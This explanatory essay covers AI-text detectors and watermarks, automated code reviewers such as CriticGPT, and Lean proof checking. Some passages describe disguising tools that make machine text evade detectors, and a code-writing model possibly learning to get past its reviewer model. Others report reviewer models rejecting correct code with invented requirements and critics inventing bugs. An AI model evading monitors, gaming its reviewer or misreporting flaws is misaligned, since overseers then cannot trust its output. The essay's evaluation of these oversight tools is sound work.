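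Experience of reading essays may not be enough to recognise machine-written ones. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, asked five admissions officers at an American public policy programme to rate how likely it was that a machine had written each of up to 100 essays. The officers' AUROC was 0.70, which the researchers call far below the accuracy of commercial detectors. But the essays came from real applications, with no record of who or what wrote them, and the researchers appear to have used the detector GPTZero to label them. If so, the figure measures how well the officers agreed with GPTZero, and GPTZero's mistakes counted against them.

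### Commercial detectors in 2025 and 2026

On the articles that Russell and colleagues used, the commercial detector Pangram did about as well as the experts' vote. Other detectors did much worse on the hardest set, the disguised articles from o1-pro. GPTZero detected 47% of them, and Binoculars, an open likelihood-based detector, detected 7%.

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, ran a larger comparison. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés, and had each of four language models write a counterpart to every passage. They tested three commercial detectors and RoBERTa, an open classifier trained on GPT-2's output. The table gives results for a single threshold of 0.5 and for thresholds they tuned separately for each genre. The ranges cover the language models and, with tuned thresholds,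 the genres too.

| Detector | False positives, threshold 0.5 | Misses, threshold 0.5 | False positives, tuned | Misses, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% | 0–0.8% | 0–2% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% | 0–2.4% | 0–7% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37% | 0–2.2% | 0–4.5% |
| RoBERTa | 95% | 0.5–1.8% | 31–78% | 0.5–51% |

Jabarian and Imas base their main ranking on tuned thresholds. They chose each threshold using the same passages on which they then measured the errors, which makes the detectors look better than they are. The chosen values are also extreme, with Pangram's at 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels. The choice between fixed and tuned thresholds matters most for Originality.ai, which missed 37% of the text from Claude Opus 4 at the fixed threshold but at most 4.5% in any genre with tuning. Pangram did well with both. RoBERTa had a low miss rate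 at 0.5 only because it flagged nearly everything.

Short passages were harder. On texts under 50 words, GPTZero missed up to 20% and Pangram up to 7%, depending on genre and model. These figures exclude news, where both did worse but there seem to have been only nine such passages.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the three commercial detectors again in June 2026, using text from newer models. The human sample was 495 passages of about 500 words each, all written before 2022, by 99 established writers. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote machine text in response to plain requests, such as a request for a short story about a lost dog, and also in imitation of particular authors.

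| Detector | Human passages flagged | Plain machine text missed | Imitations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 (10%) |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 32 of 297 (11%) |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 | 1 of 297 | 53 of 297 (18%) |

Two detectors raised no false alarms on 495 human-written texts, though their true rates could still be above zero. Of Originality.ai's 19 false alarms, 16 were on fiction. Each detector missed 24% to 29% of the imitations in scientific writing, compared with 1% to 5% in fiction. Scientific prose follows tighter conventions, which may leave less room for human and machine writing to differ.

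Epoch AI counted a verdict of "mixed" authorship as a miss. Counting it as a catch would lower the miss rate on imitations to about 6% for Pangram and 9% for GPTZero. GPTZero relies on how predictable the words are and how much that varies through a text, while Pangram is a trained classifier. They still missed nearly the same share, but the published totals don't show whether they missed the same passages.

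The admissions data offer a check on false positives outside a benchmark. Isley and colleagues ran GPTZero on essays from nearly 7,500 applications, about half of which probably date from before applicants could use ChatGPT. It flagged almost none of the older essays, but in the latest admissions cycle 56% of applicants had at least one flagged essay. Earlier research had found that detectors were more likely to flag the work of non-native English writers, but they found no sign of this among international applicants.

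### Human text that a machine has edited

These tests compare text written entirely by a person with text written entirely by a machine, but much writing now falls between the two. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had a Gemini model revise 642 published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, then ran Pangram and GPTZero on the originals and the revisions.

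| | Pangram flagged | GPTZero flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Originals from 2013–15 | 0% | 0% |
| The same abstracts after revision | 64% | 38% |
| Originals from 2023–25 | 15% | 9% |
| The same abstracts after revision | 80% | 49% |

Karr and colleagues call the revisions "light" and treat them as a stand-in for the help that universities permit, but the instructions went further. The model was to rewrite the abstract, improve the prose and make it sound more human, with at least some changes. Students who only use a chatbot to correct grammar might be flagged much less often, but the experiment did not test this.

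It is also debatable whether the flags on revised abstracts are errors. Isley and colleagues report that GPTZero's definition of "AI written" includes human text that an AI has rewritten. By that definition, GPTZero was right to flag revised abstracts, and its errors were the ones it missed. A flag becomes a false alarm when a university takes it to mean that the student did not do the work, because a detector can find signs of AI in the wording but cannot tell from the wording who had the ideas.

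The flags on recent originals are harder to interpret, because nobody knows which authors used AI. Pangram flagged 27% of recent theology abstracts and 2% of recent chemistry abstracts. Karr and colleagues interpret this as uneven detector behaviour across disciplines. But neither detector flagged any of the 152 older abstracts in theology and political science, so the ordinary style of those fields does not seem to trigger flags. More use of AI by recent authors in those fields would explain the figures at least as well.

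In the most worrying result, both detectors missed at least 96% of the machine-revised and machine-written abstracts after the researchers ran them through a commercial disguising tool. Jabarian and Imas had tested a different tool a year earlier. In their study, GPTZero missed around half or more of the disguised text in most genres, while Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages. The two studies used different tools, genres and detector versions, so it is unclear why Pangram's results differed so much. A detector's record on undisguised text is a poor guide to how well it catches text disguised to evade it.

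### A mathematical limit, and a reply to it

Even the best possible detector could fail if machines wrote exactly as people do. In 2023 Vinu Sankar Sadasivan and colleagues quantified this idea using the total variation distance, or TV, between human and machine text. TV is the largest difference, across all possible sets of texts, between the chance that a machine's text falls in the set and the chance that a person's does. One such set is all 500-word essays that use "testament" twice. TV is 0 if people and machines write every text with the same probability and 1 if they never write the same texts.

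A detector with a fixed threshold flags one particular set of texts. Its recall is the chance that a machine's text falls in that set, and its false-positive rate is the chance that a person's text does. By the definition of TV, then,

recall ≤ false-positive rate + TV.

Now draw a square with sides of length 1, with the false-positive rate along the bottom and recall up the side. As the threshold moves, the detector traces a curve from the bottom left corner to the top right, and the AUROC is the area under this curve. The inequality keeps the curve below a line that starts at height TV on the left edge and rises at 45 degrees until it reaches the top. The region above the line is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, so its area is (1 − TV)²/2. Subtracting it from the whole square gives

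AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

If TV is 0.2, the triangle's area is 0.8²/2 = 0.32, and no detector can have an AUROC above 0.68. The limit is harsher at the strict thresholds a university would want, where a detector that flags 1% of human texts could catch at most 21% of machine texts.

Chakraborty and colleagues accept the formula but reply that TV depends on how much text the detector receives. Suppose that some feature appears in 60% of a machine's social media posts and 40% of a person's, and that the posts are otherwise alike. TV for one post is 0.2. With 25 independent posts from the same account, a detector can count how many have the feature and classify the account as a machine's if 13 or more do. TV for the whole collection is about 0.69, which raises the limit on AUROC from 0.68 to about 0.95. As long as the two distributions differ, TV approaches 1 exponentially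 fast as independent samples accumulate. The researchers estimate that the number of samples needed grows with 1/TV², where TV is the value for a single sample, so halving it quadruples the number needed. Longer passages help in a similar way, though each sentence adds less than an independent sample would because sentences on one topic resemble each other.

In the researchers' experiments, detectors did better when they had more text to judge. A simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it judged two passages from the same source instead of a single passage. That is far more than a second independent passage would normally add, so the way the researchers built the pairs may have contributed. Paraphrasing cut another detector's performance by about 15%, but that detector still did better on longer text.

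The reply works well for a social media account with thousands of posts. It helps much less when a teacher has only one essay, or when the writer used a machine for only some of the text. People also write differently from one another, so the total variation distance between one student's prose and a chatbot's may be quite different from the average.

Neither argument determines how large TV is in practice, but test results give a rough minimum, because TV is at least recall minus the false-positive rate. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram caught all the plainly prompted text and flagged no human passages, so TV must be close to 1 for that material at 500 words. For the imitations of scientists, the minimum is about 0.75. Better models had not closed the gap by default by mid-2026, despite reasonable worries in 2023 that they soon would, but they could narrow it when asked to.

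### Watermarks

A company that runs a language model can also widen the gap on purpose. Google does this in its Gemini chatbot with a watermark called SynthID-Text. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) explains how the watermark works.

In the simplest version, the program draws two candidates for the next token from the model's usual probabilities. A secret key and the last four tokens seed a function that gives every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1, as if by coin toss. If only one candidate has a 1, the program picks it. Otherwise it picks between them at random. When the candidates are different tokens, the chosen token has a 1 three times out of four, because it has a 0 only if both do. When they are the same token, the chance stays at one half.

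To test a passage, a program with the key recomputes the zeros and ones and averages them. Text from any other source should average about a half. If the two candidates differ half the time, watermarked text will average five eighths, so a passage of 200 tokens should contain about 125 ones instead of 100. That is 3.5 standard deviations above chance. SynthID-Text normally runs a knockout tournament with 30 rounds, each with its own coin tosses. More rounds give more evidence per token, though later rounds add less because earlier ones have already narrowed the choice.

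A reader cannot notice this. The coin tosses favour neither candidate on average, so across all possible keys each token wins exactly as often as the model's original probabilities specify. The favoured words also change at every position, depending on the previous four tokens, so this kind of watermark creates no overused word that readers could learn to spot, as Russell's experts could with "testament". In the setting that Google uses, the watermarked model is as likely as the original to write any given response, averaged over keys. TV between a marked and an unmarked response is therefore essentially zero without the key, but can be close to 1 with it. The guarantee is weaker across many responses, which become somewhat less varied.

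Google also checked whether watermarking made users like the text less. Across about 20 million Gemini responses, some watermarked and some not, the rate of positive feedback differed by 0.01% and the rate of negative feedback by 0.02%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The watermark depends on some uncertainty about the next token. If the next token is almost certain, as in the answer to a simple factual question, both candidates will be the same and the program cannot plant a signal. Dathathri and colleagues note that more advanced models tend to be more certain, which leaves less room for a watermark. Editing also weakens the signal. Changing one token affects its own score and the seeds for the next four, so if a quarter of the tokens changed at random, only about 24% of positions would keep their original evidence. Attackers may also be able to plant a watermark in text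 that the model did not write, which would create false alarms. The method cannot detect text from companies that do not use it, or from open models that people run themselves.

The EU's AI Act has required many providers to mark generated text in machine-readable form since 2 August 2026, and a transitional period for older systems ended on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The code is voluntary and calls for watermarks on free-form text longer than 200 tokens, the law firm Freshfields reports. In August, Anthropic set out its plans for marking Claude's text, according to Uuk (2026) in *The Watermarking Era*.

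OpenAI followed in October. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's watermark catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false-positive rate of 1%, but 17% once a quarter of the words have changed. The watermark would therefore miss about one in five unedited passages at roughly the length where the code's requirement begins. Pangram did better on plain text in Epoch AI's test, but the passages were more than twice as long. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations, and the company is giving researchers access first.

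One advantage of a watermark like SynthID-Text over a classifier is that its designers can calculate the false-positive rate in advance, at least for text that nobody has tampered with and that does not quote a marked passage. The scores for unmarked text are as random as coin tosses, whatever the author's style or first language. The makers of a classifier have to estimate the rate from samples of human writing, and the estimate may not hold for people who write differently.

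## How automated reviewers and tests find bugs that programmers miss

Some automated tools find bugs by running code and others by reading it. Several of the most successful systems in 2026 do both. A language model reads the code, identifies a possible flaw, and writes a test to check whether it is real. A programmer who doubts a reported bug can often check it by running the program.

### Running code and reading it

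A test runs a program on an input that somebody chose and compares the result with the one they expected. A fuzzer runs the program on many generated inputs, such as millions of random video files, and checks for crashes. When either finds a failure, the evidence is strong because anyone can usually reproduce it with the same input. But a fuzzer can only detect a bug that produces a sign of failure it checks for. If a payroll program pays everyone 2% too little without crashing, a fuzzer that checks only for crashes will miss the error.

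A static analyser applies fixed rules to code without running it, for example to find variables that the program uses before giving them a value. Some analysers can prove that a program is free of one particular type of error, though usually with many false alarms. Static analysers have no description of what the program is for, whereas a critic can compare the code with a request in plain English. A critic can also consider situations that are hard to set up in a test. But its output is only a claim about what the program would do, and a report of no problems establishes very little about whether the code is correct.

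### A path check that looks right

McAleese and colleagues give an example that shows the difference. Someone asked ChatGPT for a Python function that opens a file but refuses any file outside the directory /safedir. ChatGPT's code converted the requested path to a full path and then checked whether it started with "/safedir". Here is what the check does with four paths:

| Requested path | Should it open? | Does the check allow it? |
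|---|---|---|
| /safedir/report.txt | Yes | Yes |
| /private/notes.txt | No | No |
| /safedir/../private/notes.txt | No | No |
| /safedir_old/notes.txt | No | Yes |

The third path uses "..", which means "go up one level", to point outside the directory. The function blocks this by converting it to a full path. The fourth path leads to a different directory whose name starts with the same eight characters, and the function opens the file.

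A programmer could easily write the first three rows as tests, see them all pass, and move on. The code is tidy, and the faulty line is worded almost like the request. A fuzzer that watches for crashes would also miss the bug, because the program opens the wrong file without crashing.

CriticGPT's comment on this line correctly identified two ways users could get around the check, similarly named directories and symbolic links (entries in one directory that point to a file somewhere else). It suggested a Python function that compares whole directory names, "or a more robust method". The suggested function fixes the fourth row but not the links, because it doesn't check where a link leads. CriticGPT also made two lesser criticisms of the same code, and McAleese and colleagues say that it overstated their severity.

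### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

OpenAI built CriticGPT on GPT-4 in 2024, and newer models have long since overtaken it. To train it, contractors first inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, then described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. In one example, the original code made n separate lists, and the altered code made n references to a single list, so changing one would change them all. McAleese and colleagues also gave contractors an existing critic and asked them to insert bugs that it missed in at least one of three attempts, though they did not enforce this strictly.

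The same contractor then ranked four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one made from their own description. Because they knew where the bug was, they could easily tell which critiques had caught it. OpenAI used the rankings to train the critic with reinforcement learning from human feedback, much as it trains ChatGPT on ratings. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse, probably because contractors often disagreed about which critique was better when they had no known bug to look for.

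In the last step, the system sampled 28 critiques of each answer and chose the one with the best score, which combined its predicted rank with a bonus for each passage it commented on. A larger bonus led to longer critiques, which caught more real bugs but also included more false reports.

### What CriticGPT caught and what it invented

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT prompted to act as a critic both caught many more of the inserted bugs than the experienced Python programmers who reviewed the same code. The paper plots the catch rates without printing the numbers, but it reports that contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time.

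CriticGPT was preferred over people only 63% of the time on bugs that earlier raters had found in ordinary ChatGPT code. A smaller gap is to be expected here, since a person had already caught each of these bugs. But McAleese and colleagues also found that CriticGPT had learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs, so its results on inserted bugs probably overstate how well it finds natural ones.

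The researchers also trained discriminators to say whether somebody had tampered with a piece of code. In the tenth of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. A model that has to point to a specific error can therefore catch bugs that a model that only gives a score misses.

The researchers sent a second person training answers that a rater had marked "flawless" but the critic had faulted, along with the critique. In 24% of cases, the second person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second raters marked "flawless" answers down that far only 6% of the time. Some of the difference may come from people deferring to a confident critique, but a fourfold increase is hard to explain by deference alone.

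But CriticGPT also invented bugs much more often than people did. To see whether people could filter these out, the researchers gave contractors critiques written by CriticGPT, which they could edit, cut or extend. Contractors often deleted comments and seldom added any.

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) stresses that reviewers preferred critiques by people working with CriticGPT to those by unassisted people more than 60% of the time. CriticGPT alone did at least as well, beating unassisted people 63% of the time. The people working with it seem to have helped mainly by removing false alarms, and they did not do this reliably. OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing an invented bug.

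In one experiment, critiques did not significantly help contractors choose between two solutions to a hard competition problem, only one of which passed its tests. The contractors had 20 minutes and could not run any code. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the contest between solutions and critiques was uneven, because they had sampled many solutions to find suitable pairs but only one critique for each solution.

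### Reviewers that search the repository and run code

CriticGPT read short, isolated pieces of code, but real bugs often come from how a change interacts with code elsewhere in a project. If a programmer changes a function so that it returns a distance in metres instead of feet, the new code may be correct and still break a dozen files that call it. A reviewer that sees only the changed lines cannot find such a bug.

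*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reviewer that OpenAI built next, which can search all of a project's files and run code to check suspected problems. With these abilities, a GPT-5 model caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for code review improved it further. By October 2025, the system was reviewing more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside OpenAI, as well as every change inside the company.

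The designers deliberately gave up some recall to get higher precision. They reason that engineers will bypass a reviewer that is slow or noisy, and then it protects nobody. They put the value of posting a comment as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose that checking a comment takes half an hour, and that a false alarm wastes the equivalent of another hour through needless changes and lost trust. If the bug would take five hours to fix later, the comment is worth posting when it has more than a 25% chance of being right. If the bug would take only one hour to fix, the chance must be more than 75%. A reviewer should therefore report a serious bug on fairly weak evidence, but a small problem only on strong evidence. For the automated checks used in training code-writing models, OpenAI instead tries to catch as many mistakes as possible,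 since no engineer has to read those alarms.

Authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, but this figure does not measure the reviewer's precision. An author may ignore a correct comment because the problem is minor, or make a harmless change to satisfy a wrong one. Authors may also fail to recognise that a comment is correct. Trębacz, in a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, said that she had several times thought a comment on her own code was wrong and found out only after an hour's work that it was right. Experienced engineers hired to evaluate the reviewer also struggled to judge comments on code they did not maintain. Alarms about bugs are easier to check than alarms about synthetic speech, but checking them can still take more time than most people will spend.

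Recall is even harder to measure. Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer on issues that people had already confirmed, and it found a large share of them even with little compute. The test did not include bugs that nobody had noticed, so it does not measure how many of those the reviewer misses.

The model that reviews the code also writes much of it, so the reviewer could share the writer's misconceptions, and the writer might even learn to produce code that gets past the reviewer. As a rough check, OpenAI compares how often authors act on the reviewer's comments. They acted on 53% of comments on human-written changes and 46% of comments on changes written entirely by its coding agent, Codex. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both. That seems a little generous, because in their test on known issues, the reviewer also found fewer of the issues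 in Codex's code, and its performance there fell faster when it had less computing time.

Trębacz reported that some engineers had begun to treat the absence of comments as a sign that code was safe. The preference for precision makes this more dangerous, because the reviewer is meant to withhold comments about problems it is unsure of. This makes the comments it does post more trustworthy, but it also makes the absence of comments weaker evidence that the code is sound.

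### Reviewers that reject correct code

False alarms can be a much worse problem for reviewers that cannot run code. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five language models whether solutions to more than 700 small programming tasks met the written requirements. Each task had one correct solution and one buggy one. The models answered only yes or no in one version of the experiment, also explained their answer in a second, and had to explain and repair any fault in a third.

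The table shows the results for the three commercial models on HumanEval, one of the three collections of tasks. The first figure in each cell is the share of correct programs that the model rejected, which is the false-positive rate, and the second is the share of buggy programs it accepted. (Jin and Chen use these terms the other way round.)

| Model | Yes or no | With explanation | With explanation and repair |
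|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% / 2% | 59% / 0% | 73% / 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26% / 9% | 23% / 7% | 34% / 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% / 2% | 34% / 1% | 36% / 1% |

Asking for more detail generally made the models stricter. They missed fewer bugs, but GPT-4o in particular began to reject most of the correct programs. On MBPP, a larger collection, GPT-4o accepted 19 buggy programs when it answered yes or no. With the longest prompt, it accepted almost none, but the number of correct programs it rejected rose from 184 to 451. Asking the model for a repair may suggest that the program has a bug.

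These error rates would be a serious problem where most code is correct. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 programs have a bug and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviews them all with the longest prompt. It would flag about 99 of the buggy programs and 324 of the correct ones, so only 23% of the flagged programs would have a bug.

Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 explanations for wrongly rejecting a program. In 48% of them, the model claimed that the logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which the program would fail. In another 14%, it added a requirement that was not in the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare. The explanations were therefore mostly claims about behaviour, which someone could check by running the code.

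The experiment probably exaggerates the problem for current reviewers, because its models are well behind those of late 2026 and none of them could run the programs. Some rejections may also have been reasonable. Each task's official solution counted as correct, but a one-sentence requirement can leave unclear what a program should do with an empty list or a negative number. Still, the experiment gives a good reason to let a reviewer run tests to check the bugs it reports. Jin and Chen propose a filter that runs both the original program and the model's repair on a set of tests before anyone acts on the rejection.

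### Old flaws in heavily reviewed software

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had the same trouble with models that only read code. Its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that early experiments with GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 showed some promise but raised too many false alarms to use widely. Both the models and the procedure have since changed. Newer systems write and run a test case for each suspected bug and discard those they cannot reproduce.

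In April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model had found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg that people had overlooked. Nearly every major service that handles video relies on FFmpeg, and researchers have written papers on how to fuzz programs like it. The coding mistake behind the vulnerability dates from 2003, and a reorganisation of the code in 2010 turned it into a security flaw.

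The flaw appears only when a video frame has far more separate parts than any normal video would use. Randomly generated files would hardly ever meet this condition, which is presumably why fuzzers missed the flaw. A person reading the code would have had to notice that two harmless-looking choices in different places conflict in this case.

Anthropic confirmed its findings in several steps. The model worked in an isolated environment with FFmpeg's source code, where it could run the program to test suspected bugs. The researchers used AddressSanitizer, a tool that adds checks to a program and reports invalid memory accesses. They then used a second run of the model to assess whether each reported bug was real and important. Professional security reviewers checked reports of the most severe bugs before Anthropic sent them to the software's maintainers.

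The researchers say they have not yet had a false alarm in FFmpeg. Earlier, they sent Mozilla 112 bugs found by another model, Claude Opus 4.6, and all 112 were real. But these results apply to memory errors, which a machine can recognise with near certainty. This is one reason Carlini and colleagues give for concentrating on them. AddressSanitizer would not flag the path check, because opening a file in /safedir_old is not a memory error.

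Anthropic, which sells the model, writes that the flaw had escaped "every fuzzer and human who has reviewed the code". We can know only that nobody reported it, since an attacker who found it would have kept quiet. Anthropic also considers the flaw hard to exploit and not critical. The search of FFmpeg took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000. A similar search of the operating system OpenBSD took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. It found a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other problems.

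Mozilla's report is in some ways better evidence, because it comes from the people who had to fix the bugs. It lists 271 security bugs that the same model found and that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. The examples it published from its wider search include a 15-year-old bug, a 20-year-old bug and a table-handling bug that fuzzers had missed for years. In April 2026, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

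Mozilla gives a bug a high rating based on symptoms, such as a memory error that AddressSanitizer reports, without requiring anyone to show how to attack Firefox with it. It assumes that a determined attacker could develop an attack. In most cases an attacker would need to combine several such bugs to take control of the browser.

It is also unclear how many of these bugs people were unable to spot and how many were in code that nobody had read closely for years. This difference matters for claims about the limits of human review. The number of bugs found doesn't measure recall, because Mozilla says Firefox has more hidden bugs and nobody knows how many the model missed.

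### Why passing tests does not show that code is correct

Even a simple program usually has too many possible inputs to test. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion inputs. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take more than 580 years.

Testers therefore have to sample. If a bug affects a share q of all inputs and the tests are independent random draws, the chance that n tests all miss it is (1 − q)ⁿ. If a bug affects 1% of inputs, 25 tests will all miss it 78% of the time, and it takes about 300 tests to bring this down to 5%. Bugs like the one in FFmpeg affect a much smaller share of inputs, so random testing may not find them in any reasonable time. Programmers can do better by choosing unusual inputs, but only if they think of the right ones.

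In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) had language models write solutions to competition problems that each came with about 25 tests, and collected many wrong programs that passed between 70% and 90% of the tests. If a programmer had written only five of a problem's 25 tests, picked at random, a program that fails three of the 25 would have had about an even chance of passing all five.

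The full set of tests can miss bugs too. Venkatkrishna and colleagues used only problems whose tests had rejected more than 90% of the incorrect programs that users had submitted. This standard is sensible, but for some problems nearly one wrong program in ten could still have passed every test. Their labels of "correct" and "incorrect" depend on these tests, and much other research on code relies on tests in the same way.

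Automatically generated tests take less work to produce, but they often leave parts of a program untested. The right result can also be hard to specify in advance, especially for an open-ended task. Some developers avoid both problems by training a model to predict whether code would pass, without running it. Venkatkrishna and colleagues note that earlier such verifiers were brittle, and that their predictions could change when someone rewrote a program without changing its behaviour.

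A test can also be wrong in the same way as the program. If a programmer thinks a discount applies to orders over $100, but the company meant orders of $100 or more, the programmer's tests will pass even though both the code and the tests are wrong. Whoever wrote the path check would probably have left /safedir_old out of the tests too, because anyone who had thought of that case would have written the check differently. The same applies when one model writes both the code and its tests.

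## How proof checkers and automated graders find errors in mathematics

A long mathematical proof can contain a false step that referees miss. Proof checkers look for such steps in formal proofs. A grader is a language model that looks for them in ordinary mathematical prose and returns a score or a list of errors. Proof checkers rarely accept an invalid proof, but someone must first translate the argument into a formal language. Graders don't need this translation, but they make many more mistakes.

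### How a proof checker works

The machine-checked results of 2026 mostly rely on a proof checker called Lean. A user writes a statement in Lean's language and then a proof of it. This complete example is about cancelling a factor from both sides of an equation:

```
theorem cancel (a b c : ℝ) (ha : a ≠ 0)
    (h : a * b = a * c) : b = c :=
  mul_left_cancel₀ ha h
```

The first line introduces three real numbers and the assumption ha, that a is not zero. The second line adds the assumption h, that ab = ac, and gives the conclusion, b = c. The third line is the proof, which uses a rule from Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that Lean users have built. The rule needs proofs that a is not zero and that ab = ac. Mathlib proves this rule from simpler ones, which rest on definitions and a few axioms.

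Lean treats each statement as a type and each proof as an object of that type, much as a programming language treats 7 as an object of the type "integer". To check a proof, a small program called the kernel works out the proof's type and compares it with the statement. The kernel does this with a short list of rules, one of which combines a proof of "P implies Q" with a proof of P to give a proof of Q. People rarely write out every step. They use search programs or language models to fill in the details, and these tools don't have to be reliable, because the kernel checks their output.

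A proof checker can catch the error in a well-known false proof that 2 = 1. Let x and y both be 1. Then x² = xy, and subtracting y² from both sides gives x² − y² = xy − y². Factoring gives (x − y)(x + y) = (x − y)y. Cancelling x − y leaves x + y = y, or 2 = 1. A hurried reader may accept the cancellation because it is an ordinary step. In Lean, the author would have to prove that x − y is not zero, which is impossible because x and y are equal. The kernel would therefore reject the argument at that line.

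Lean can also accept a file that proves nothing. An author can write "sorry" in place of a missing step, or add an unproved claim as an axiom. Lean warns about "sorry" and can list every axiom a theorem depends on, so both are easy to find if somebody looks. A bug in the kernel would be more serious. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, points out that Lean has had at least one such bug that could have let a false statement through. Because the kernel is small, programmers can write independent versions of it and check the same proof with several.

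### The Kepler conjecture and the limits of refereeing

In 1611 Johannes Kepler proposed that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more of space than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74%. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, with some 300 pages of text and about three gigabytes of computer programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned it to twelve referees, who reported after several years that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all of the computer calculations. The editor told Hales that the referees had run out of energy. The journal still published the proof in 2005.

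Hales had by then started a project to formalise the whole argument. More than twenty people worked on it, using two older proof checkers, HOL Light and Isabelle, and they finished in August 2014. They corrected mistakes in the published proof, but none that overturned the theorem. The referees had more to check than they could get through, even with years to spend. They were experts, so a lack of knowledge was probably not the main obstacle.

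Formalisation can also show that a published theorem is wrong. In *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean* (2026), the physicist Joseph Tooby-Smith describes translating a widely cited 2006 paper into Lean. The paper gave conditions for the stability of the two Higgs doublet model, a possible extension of the standard theory of particle physics. The translation exposed an error in the paper's argument that invalidated its main theorem.

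### What machine checking settled in 2026

Formalisation has become much faster since Hales's project. In July 2026, an AI system settled the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem about maps defined by polynomials. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works on Lean, told Fortune (2026) that Lean had already verified the proof by the time he woke up. He also said that language models tend to cover gaps with plausible filler and could not yet produce a delicate 150-page proof, but by October OpenAI had a 1,147-page proof.

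That month, OpenAI also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps. According to the hypothesis, for some fixed δ above zero, every algorithm needs at least 2^(δn) steps on the hardest problems. OpenAI's algorithm takes 2^(o(n)) steps, where o(n) shrinks as a share of n toward zero as n grows, so for any such δ it takes fewer than 2^(δn) steps once n is large enough.

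Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another such algorithm, found by an internal Claude model, along with a formalisation in Lean. The paper's page on the Hexagon repository labels the text as primarily AI-generated and lists human understanding of it as "some parts". Before proof checkers, there would have been little reason to believe a result that its own publishers only partly understood. Here Lean's kernel has checked every step, and people can work out afterwards why the algorithm is fast.

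OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture in November, and the disproof passed Lean, as Sophie Huiberts reported in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026). The conjecture held that any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron are connected by a path of edges whose length is bounded by a polynomial in the number of dimensions and faces. Corners, edges and path lengths are fairly elementary ideas, so experts should be able to easily tell whether the formal statement matches the conjecture.

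Some statements are much harder to write formally than others. In September, OpenAI showed that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down by developing a singularity. Quanta Magazine reports that a Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. A formal version of that theorem has to define what counts as a solution of the equations. The existence proof for quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, has to define an entire physical theory.

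### Whether the theorem is the one people meant

A proof checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number 2n above 2 is the sum of two primes p and q. Someone might write the condition in Lean as 2n − p − q = 0, but Lean's subtraction for natural numbers gives 0 whenever the true answer would be negative. Any two large enough primes would then satisfy the condition, and a beginner could "prove" a famous open problem in a few lines. Lean's kernel would accept the proof because the theorem as written is true.

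A theorem about running times depends on a formal definition of what a computer can do in one step. If the definition allows too much, every problem becomes easy. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them.

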